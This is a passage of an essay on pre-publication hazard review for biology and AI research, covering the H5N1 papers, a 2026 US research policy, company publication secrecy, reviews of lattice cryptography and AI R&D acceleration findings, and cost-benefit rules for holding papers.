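The best-known case began in 2011, when two teams separately submitted papers on altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between mammals. The editors of *Science* and *Nature* asked the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board voted unanimously that December against publishing either paper unless the authors removed the details needed to repeat the experiments. Its members thought the benefits for vaccines and monitoring wild birds didn't justify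 the risk of misuse. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, the board changed its advice, and both papers appeared in full that year.

*Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* reports that editors and advisers decided to publish papers on the 1918 flu virus, another bird flu and horsepox. In each case somebody had identified the hazard, so the difficulty was deciding what to do about it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that since 1985 US policy has offered only two options for fundamental research, open publication or classification as a government secret. Classifying the bird flu work was impractical because the researchers had already done it in an unclassified setting. Removing the details would have required some other legal basis, such as export controls.

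Reviewers also had little help in weighing risks against benefits. Lev and Samimian-Darash (2014), in *Biosecurity Policy in the US*, call this probably the most complicated part of the process and say it had received little attention. British research funders began checking grant applications for potential misuse in 2005, but *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that institutions adopting such reviews said little publicly about how they carried them out. Outsiders therefore can't learn much from the cases that reviewers considered and let through.

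### US policy in late 2026

In *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015), Imperiale and Casadevall judged that the "dual use" label had failed to identify which research needs extra scrutiny. On 20 July 2026, the US government replaced its 2024 policy on dual-use research with the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The new policy focuses on what an experiment could produce and covers work with any germ or toxin, whereas earlier rules relied on lists.

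The policy lists seven outcomes, such as a germ that spreads more easily or that vaccines no longer stop. The government won't pay for an experiment that has a substantial risk of producing one of them if the result could seriously harm society. If the risk is smaller but real, the researcher and a committee at the university or company have to write an assessment of risks and benefits, and a new independent board advises the funding agency, if possible within 90 days. Researchers who hide such work, or fail to recognize and report it, can lose federal funding for up to five years.

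The review mainly covers research plans, and the policy only suggests that journals "consider" reviewing potentially dangerous manuscripts more strictly. Reviewing early makes it more likely that a refusal will prevent harm, because there is no result yet to leak. But early reviewers would miss unexpected results like those of the mousepox experiment. To address this, the government tells researchers to keep checking their work, stop at once if it may have become dangerous, and report it within 24 hours.

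The new board can also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their work is not dangerous. If it audited 500 of 2,000 such statements at random and found one that was wrong, it could estimate that about four of the 2,000 were wrong. This would give the government a rough estimate of its reviewers' recall, which the journals never had.

The policy's most important provision for AI exempts purely computational research from its prohibitions unless a listed foreign country or institution is involved. This research includes developing biological models and using them to design new organisms. Researchers who want to make a computer-designed germ with federal money need a review. An official group will monitor AI in biology, but the policy doesn't require a hazard review before someone publishes a protein design model.

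The policy also leaves a gap in privately funded research. It covers such research at institutions that also receive federal money, but only encourages other institutions to follow similar rules. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* estimates that government now provides less than half of US life science funding, and notes that a drug company paid for the horsepox work.

It is too early to judge how well the policy works. CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, reported in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research* that the policy would take effect in mid-November 2026, but research institutions have until January 2027 to set up their committees. ASM objected that the policy's broad definitions would obstruct work against infectious diseases. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu, officials had suspended 40 projects in 2025 under an earlier order, about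 half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules for dangerous research, thought the policy could be too loose or too strict, depending on how officials apply it.

### AI research and company secrets

In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large AI companies, published six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. It asked researchers to disclose more about their work and make it normal to discuss its consequences. It asked research leaders to review those consequences earlier in a project and praise people who point out harmful ones. It also asked conferences and journals to make the discussion of consequences part of peer review and to set up a separate process for papers that seem risky.

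The advice to review research earlier suits AI particularly well, because researchers usually post their papers online before a conference reviews them. By the time NIPS reviewed the transformer paper, the model was already "the talk of the community" and one reviewer had rebuilt it, so rejecting the paper would have kept nothing secret. But the recommendations are voluntary, and the proposed praise for finding problems is unlikely to outweigh the rewards for publishing first.

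Some companies have become much stricter about publishing research since 2025, though not necessarily because of hazards. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. Current and former staff said that the company wanted to protect its lead over competitors and was more reluctant to publish results that made its Gemini models look bad. One researcher said they couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now.

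A commercial review might hold back papers that a hazard review would pass. In 2017, hazard reviewers would probably have seen "Attention Is All You Need" as a harmless paper about translation, while a manager could have seen a valuable general method. Keeping the method secret would have delayed its harmful uses, but also its use in protein research. A manager reviewing for commercial value has no reason to consider either effect, and is free to publish a dangerous result that has no commercial value. When a company withholds a paper, outsiders usually can't tell whether it was worried about harm or about competitors. They had the same difficulty when AlphaFold 3 was published without its code.

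### Two reviews in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published mathematical results about *lattice cryptography*, a kind of encryption that hides a secret in a grid with a very large number of dimensions. Two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on it and are meant to withstand future quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical way to attack these standards with a quantum computer.

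Two weeks earlier, on 16 November, Anthropic had shown the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. The panel published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as Anthropic's papers. To examine how much the attack threatened the standards, the panel had used AI models to improve the attack and estimate the resources it would require. The assessment describes no vote on whether Anthropic should publish and no power to prevent publication.

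The danger depends on how the number of steps in the attack grows. For a fixed number of building blocks of size n, the attack takes about n^(log n) steps, leaving out some large factors. With logarithms to base 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises this number from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, whereas an attack that needed 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Bigger blocks therefore give much less extra protection against the new attack than cryptographers had hoped. However, the standards keep n at 256 and add security by using more blocks. The omitted factors are also so large that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the weakest versions of the standards.

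CIRG therefore advised people to keep moving to the new standards, since quantum computers could break older systems with far fewer resources. But it expected others to improve the attack soon, and recommended choosing the highest practical security level and combining different kinds of encryption. Nobody could have taken that advice if Anthropic had kept the results secret. The two weeks gave experts time to assess the danger and publish their assessment with the papers. This was especially useful because rumours of a "bombshell" had been circulating for days.

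The review successfully judged how serious the hazard was, but it didn't test whether anyone could foresee a use. An attack on encryption has an obvious harmful use, so Anthropic knew which experts to ask. A footnote in the panel's assessment mentions a use that was harder to foresee. Researchers had recently used OpenAI's October refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to build separate attacks on structured lattices. These attacks need no quantum computer and are slightly faster than exponential. To foresee them, a hazard reviewer would have had to see that a result about a logic problem could help to attack encryption. A specialist might well have thought of this, because the two fields are closely related, but a general ethics panel probably wouldn't have.

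In the other case, Anthropic controlled what the reviewers could publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used extensive internal data to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

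That could be a hazard, if faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. Any company would also want to keep it from its competitors, and either motive would lead to the same redactions. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and say which findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they can't check whether the redactions were necessary.

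Redactions can also change the impression a document gives. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR was allowed to read, Anthropic gave a best estimate of just under 2 and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

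Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all, and suggested that Congress demand the full version. Someone without a commercial interest could then check the evidence without competitors or attackers seeing it. This would be a third option, besides publishing and withholding, that the bird flu reviewers did not have.

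### When it is worth holding a paper

Suppose that 20,000 papers appear in a year and that 10 of them could enable serious harm. Reviewers could read all of them quickly, or choose 500 that seem most likely to be dangerous and read those carefully:

| | All 20,000 papers | 500 chosen papers |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous papers in the group | 10 | 8 |
| Hazardous papers that reviewers catch | Half, or 5 | Three quarters, or 6 |
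| Harmless papers that they wrongly flag | 2%, or about 400 | 10%, or about 49 |
| Total flagged | About 405 | About 55 |
| Precision | 1.2% | 10.9% |
| Recall, out of all 10 | 50% | 60% |

The careful reviewers wrongly flag a larger share of the papers they read, because harmless papers on dangerous subjects are hard to tell from harmful ones. They still do better overall, catching one more hazardous paper and raising about 350 fewer flags. But this depends on which 500 papers they are given. If those included only 6 of the 10 hazardous papers, careful reviewers would catch 4.5 on average, fewer than reviewers who read everything quickly. Choosing the 500 therefore requires a forecast of which papers are hazardous, and the selection must include at least 7 of the 10 for careful review to catch more of them than quick review.

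Once reviewers have flagged a paper, they need a rule for whether to hold it back. Holding is worthwhile if

p × a × H > C

where p is the chance that publishing the paper leads to serious harm, a is the share of that harm that holding it would avert, H is the size of the harm, and C is the cost of holding. The cost includes delayed benefits, and defenders are among those who lose them.

Suppose that one hazardous paper in twenty leads to harm, that the harm would be $1 billion, that holding the paper averts half of it, and that holding costs $1 million. For a paper flagged in the quick review, the expected harm averted by holding it is 1.2% × 5% × 50% × $1 billion, or about $310,000 if the 1.2% is left unrounded. That is less than $1 million, so the reviewers should publish. For a paper flagged in the careful review, it is about $2.7 million, so they should hold it. The same paper could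 be flagged in both reviews, and the decisions differ only because a flag from the careful review is more likely to be correct.

It is easy to overestimate a, the share of the harm that holding a paper averts. If another group will publish the same result in six months, and the harm would be spread evenly over ten years, holding the paper averts only 5% of it. The $2.7 million then falls to about $270,000. Rediscovery is common. Two teams submitted similar bird flu papers in the same year, and Yang Song developed a close relative of diffusion models without knowing about them. However, a six-month delay can avert nearly all the harm if most of it would come before a defence is ready and defenders use the time to prepare one.

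Several groups may also have the same result already. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the *unilateralist's curse* in 2016. If any one of several well-meaning groups can act alone, the most optimistic group determines whether the action happens, and that group has probably underestimated the danger the most. Suppose five other groups could publish and each independently has an 80% chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so at least one will probably publish. In the example, *a* falls from 50% to about 16%, and the value of holding falls to about $890,000, just below the cost.

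Journals have a similar problem, because authors can take a refused paper elsewhere. At a meeting described in *Science Editor*, editors discussed whether to warn another journal that a paper refused over dual-use concerns might be on its way, and concluded only that it depends on the case. Almost all thought a single policy for every journal would be problematic. But without some agreement, the least cautious journal determines whether a paper is published. Giving every reviewer a veto would produce the opposite mistake, because the most fearful reviewer could block a paper alone.

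Groups that each make this calculation alone will often publish, so Shevlane and Dafoe wanted each group to ask what the whole field should do. A large enough harm can also outweigh everything else. If the harm were a pandemic costing $10 trillion, even the six-month delay would be worth about $2.7 billion. Reviewers know least about the chance and size of the worst harms, so they can't settle the most important cases with a formula.

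### Choosing what to review

The simplest way to choose 500 papers is by subject, and another is to look at what a result makes possible. A rough comparison on five papers shows how differently the two would have worked:

| Paper | Is it in a listed field? | Does the result show a dangerous ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Mousepox (2001) | No, if the list covers human diseases | Yes, it overcame a vaccine |
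| Diffusion models (2015) | No | No |
| The transformer (2017) | No | No |
| Toxic molecules, by Urbina's team (2022) | Yes | Yes, though the molecules were untested |
| Lattice attack (2026) | Yes | Only in theory |

Subject lists take little effort to apply, and authors can tell in advance whether their work needs review. But the lists go out of date, and they give authors a reason to describe their work in other terms, as vision researchers did when they called people "objects". A review based on the abilities that research provides would have caught the mousepox experiment, but such criteria are vague, which is the main complaint about the new US policy. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told reporters that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all research related to infectious disease.

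AI models' abilities are also hard to measure. A developer can test whether a model matches virologists on a written exam, but mid-2025 models that did well on such tests gave novices no significant help in a laboratory. Reviewers who relied on the exam would flag hazards too early, while waiting for a laboratory trial, which takes months, would often mean flagging them too late.

Neither method would have caught the two general techniques that spread furthest. Adding a trigger for every paper whose technique works on any kind of data would send a large part of machine learning to reviewers, who would have no particular harm to look for. The NeurIPS exemption for foundational research avoids this burden but leaves these techniques unexamined. It seems more practical to let general techniques through and review their first adaptations for proteins, voices or faces, when the use is visible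 and there are fewer steps to harm. In 2019 that would have meant reviewing protein transformers, and reviewers could have consulted protein scientists.

### Choosing who reviews

The most encouraging results in the record came from people who knew the field where the harm would occur. Disarmament experts helped a team of drug designers see a danger it had overlooked for years. DeepMind consulted biologists and security specialists about AlphaFold, and Anthropic consulted cryptographers. At NeurIPS, an ethics reviewer named marketers and the police as likely users of a method for identifying people.

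An organizer has to guess the field of use before inviting anyone from it, which is easy for an attack on encryption but almost impossible for a new kind of neural network. The US policy partly addresses this by requiring a standing board whose members come from areas as varied as microbiology, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. A conference could similarly send each unusual paper to two or three people from distant fields and ask how they would use it. Nobody has tested whether they would name the right uses, and a specialist in the wrong field might only add false alarms.

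Experts can also be wrong about their own field. In the laboratory trial, virologists overestimated the novices' chances more than the superforecasters did. The virologists only had to judge a danger that someone else had described, so identifying a harmful use and estimating its likelihood may require different people. Reviewers from the field where a method would be used may have conflicts of interest, since some would benefit from getting the method early and others might lose funding if the public became alarmed. Adding reviewers also increases the number of people who know the dangerous idea.

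*COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* proposes that more journals publish reviewers' comments alongside dual-use papers. Others could then learn from past judgments, most of which the biology journals have kept private. The comments would need editing, though, because a good explanation of why a paper is dangerous can be more useful to an attacker than the paper.

### Releasing in stages and reviewing again

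Delaying publication helps only if somebody uses the time. OpenAI used the nine months of GPT-2's staged release to look for misuse, while CIRG's members needed only two weeks for their assessment. A delay of a few months won't restore people's trust in a familiar voice, but banks could use it to change how they confirm payments.

Staged release works better for models than for ideas, because a developer can first give a model to a few hundred people and see what they try to do with it, while a reader who understands a paper has the whole idea at once. But a test stage doesn't prevent misuse by itself. Stability AI gave Stable Diffusion to researchers and more than 10,000 testers before releasing it to everyone, and people still used the public version to make sexual pictures of real people. The developer has to act on what it sees, and testers who know they are being watched may behave better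 than the public. Rivals can also catch up between stages, as they did with GPT-2, and a company may call a delay a safety measure when it mainly wants to stay ahead. To reduce suspicion of this, the company can announce at the start how long the delay will last and what evidence would extend it.

Some dangers appear only years after publication, because they depend on inventions that don't exist yet. Even careful reviewers of the 2015 paper on diffusion models could not have found serious misuse. The US policy requires institutions to check approved high-risk projects at least once a year while the government funds them, and requires officials to review the policy itself at least every four years. Nothing similar exists for published AI methods. Even four years would be a long time in this field, where general models became able to operate protein design programs within about two years.

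A second review can't withdraw a published idea, but it could still inform later safeguards and publication decisions. At 20,000 papers a year, reviewers would have 100,000 old papers to consider after five years. Instead of rereading them all, they could start from each major new ability and ask which older methods it makes more dangerous. When general models became able to run specialized programs, for example, reviewers could have gone back to the programs that had seemed safe because only experts could use them. They could then have told DNA companies what to screen for and helped a developer decide whether to publish the next version.

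CIRG bases its advice on the same idea. It wants engineers to build systems that let them quickly replace one kind of encryption with another, so they don't have to know in advance which kind will fail. It also asks AI companies to report which systems they tried to break, how hard they tried and which ones resisted. Hazard reviewers in other fields rarely have this information. They hear about successful attacks, but without a count of failed attempts they can't tell whether a warning was wrong or nobody had yet tried hard enough.
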